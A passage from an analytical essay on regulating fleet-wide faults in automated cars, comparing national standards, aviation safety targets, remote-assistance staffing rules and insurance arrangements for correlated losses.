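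It is unclear how much safer the public wants automated cars to be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance could take a hundredfold improvement. The fleet in the worked example is five times as safe counting only ordinary deaths, and two and a half times as safe by expected loss. To be four times as safe by expected loss, it would need a yearly fault chance of 0.25% or less. To be a hundred times as safe, it would at least have to cut its ordinary deaths from 200 to fewer than ten.

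The main reply is that stricter tests lead to more deaths. If a regulator waited for cars four times as safe while the chance of the fault stayed at 1%, the delay would cause 600 expected deaths a year. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 blog post by Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares robotaxis with a medical trial. Doctors stop a trial early if the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo, and the surgeon thinks automated cars have reached that point. The post also quotes a critic who draws the opposite lesson, that a drug trial with as many deaths as automated driving would have been halted.

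The critic's version is weak, because people also die in successful drug trials, and what matters is whether more die with the treatment than without it. The surgeon's version is sound for ordinary crashes. But patients in a trial mostly react to a drug one at a time, so doctors can see the harm building up and stop the trial. A fault that strikes many vehicles at once might give no such warning.

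The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because many of the extra conditions need not keep cars off the road for long. Suppose a company in the worked example must spend three months adding a way for its cars to park without a connection. The delay leads to 150 additional expected deaths. If the change lowers the fault's yearly chance only from 1% to 0.9%, it prevents 20 expected deaths a year and makes up for the delay in seven and a half years. If it halves the chance, it makes up for the delay in a year and a half. If the fault's true yearly chance was 1%, a requirement to demonstrate 73 years without the fault occurring could never prevent as many expected deaths as the delay would cause.

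### What current rules test for

Existing rules mostly concern the behaviour of one vehicle. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, engineers assess each hazard separately and are not explicitly required to add up the risk of the whole system. UL 4600, a standard written for automated vehicles, highly recommends adding it up. Neither approach determines how many vehicles may fail together. Koopman and Widen list mass strandings among the problems that the usual definitions of safety no longer cover adequately.

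| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main test | Fleet-wide faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's positive risk balance | Ethics commission's recommendation from 2017 | Less harm than human driving | Covered only if the analyst includes them in expected harm |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024, with full operation planned for 2027 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | No separate numerical test |
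| EU approval rules | In force since 2022 | No unreasonable risk | Indirect, through rules on updates and cybersecurity |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Issued, with amendments planned | Audit, safety case and tests | No separate numerical test |
| US crash reports and recalls | In force | No unreasonable defect | Mostly after incidents occur |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Published, mandatory from July 2027 | At least as safe as a competent and attentive driver | Lost connections, in the approval draft |
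| Aviation's one-in-a-billion target | In force | Catastrophic failures extremely improbable | Shared causes within one aircraft |

The British test is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because careful and competent people don't drive drunk. If drivers who met that standard would cause 700 deaths a year in the worked example instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would fall from 4% to 2.5%, and the fleet would still pass at 1%. But a regulator could conclude that each car drives as well as a careful person without considering whether all of them could fail at the same time.

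The EU rules initially limited production to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Such a limit also restricts how many cars a fault could affect, whether or not the drafters intended this. Manufacturers must also have approved systems for managing cybersecurity and software updates, the two most obvious ways for one mistake to spread through a fleet.

In November 2026, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US jointly proposed at least two rounds of amendments to the UN rules, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Its author compiled the guide with the help of language models and checked it with experts in China, but warns that it is not authoritative. Governments could use the amendments to add a test for shared faults.

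American regulators usually act after incidents. NHTSA can order a recall when it links a specific behaviour or design defect to a pattern of harm, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically considered whether the vehicle is safer than human drivers overall. This approach works well for faults that repeat, such as driving past school buses, because a good overall safety record doesn't prevent a recall. It is much less useful for a fault that affects many vehicles at once, because there may be no earlier incidents to form a pattern. A system built around crash reports also doesn't cover a mass stoppage without a collision.

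China has come closest to regulating a specific shared dependency. The approval draft of its standard, completed on 16 June 2026, required cars to use their own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance, according to 凤凰网. The government issued the final standard on 30 July, and it covers remote assistance, TechNode reports. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 automation and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

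Manufacturers will have to pass an assessment of their safety management, a review of their documents, and tests by an outside organisation on closed courses, on roads and in simulation. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also describes conditions for "minimum risk" manoeuvres, the response that stopped the cars in Wuhan. Testing one car at a time would still not reveal the traffic jams that hundreds of disconnected cars can cause.

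Local rules in China deal with that problem more directly. Under measures that Shanghai adopted in October 2026, a company testing or demonstrating cars without a safety officer on board must have one remote officer per car or, with special permission, one for every three cars. If a car cannot continue, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The joint working group that oversees the tests must also approve major software changes in advance, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

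In the earlier example of a city with 800 robotaxis, one officer for every three cars would mean about 267 officers. If each request took a minute, they could answer 267 a minute, well above the 160 that arrived during the blackout. That level of staffing would be expensive and may discourage companies from expanding services that would save lives. A company could instead arrange for more staff in emergencies, but a regulator would have to test whether the extra staff could start work quickly enough.

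Aviation rules are stricter about shared causes. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be able to cause one. Manufacturers must also look for events, such as a fire, that could disable several supposedly independent systems. Because nobody could demonstrate a failure probability for software, the authorities instead require more rigorous development where a failure would be worse. These safeguards can still fail when a company misjudges how dangerous a fault would be, as happened with the 737 MAX. The FAA's own risk estimate after the first crash did not lead it to ground the aircraft.

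Copying the aviation target into road rules would not solve the problem. At 30 miles an hour, the fleet in the worked example would drive about three billion hours a year, so it could meet the target and still have three catastrophic failures a year. That would be a remarkable achievement if each failure were one fatal crash, but intolerable if each disabled the whole fleet. A target for shared faults therefore has to be set per fleet-year and specify how many people a fault could harm.

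### How insurers limit losses that arrive together

Insurers can pay for thousands of separate crashes because the number changes little from year to year. A fleet-wide fault could trigger thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers protect themselves by limiting what they pay for any one event, excluding some causes, spreading coverage across companies that use different systems, and buying reinsurance. Reinsurers also set limits, so the victims, the company or the government may have to bear the largest losses.

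A limit also weakens the company's incentive to prevent the fault. At $8 million a death, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency has used, the fault in the worked example would cause $160 billion of harm, or $1.6 billion a year on average. If insurers covered only the first $10 billion, their expected payment would be $100 million a year. A premium based on that payment would reflect only a sixteenth of the expected harm, so halving the chance of the fault would save the company far less than it would be worth to everyone else.

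The accident record can do little to help insurers with such a fault. Jang's 2026 pricing model, based on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, allows each software release to raise or lower the claim rate in every city at once, but its starting assumptions make even a tenfold increase very unlikely. The fault in the worked example would kill more than 36,000 times as many people in one day as the fleet's ordinary crashes kill on an average day. The model also predicts the number of claims but not their size, so it is better suited to setting premiums for everyday crashes than to estimating how large a disaster an insurer could survive.

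In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. The requests were not specifically about robotaxis, but some in the industry worried that a mistake in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* warns that insurers may be unable to cover some large cyberattacks on automated cars, which could leave victims without compensation. It suggests governments consider acting as reinsurer of last resort. The United States has a related arrangement for nuclear power, in which all reactor operators contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. A similar pool for robotaxis would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' precautions. If taxpayers backed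 the pool, the government could make staged updates and tested local fallbacks a condition of joining.
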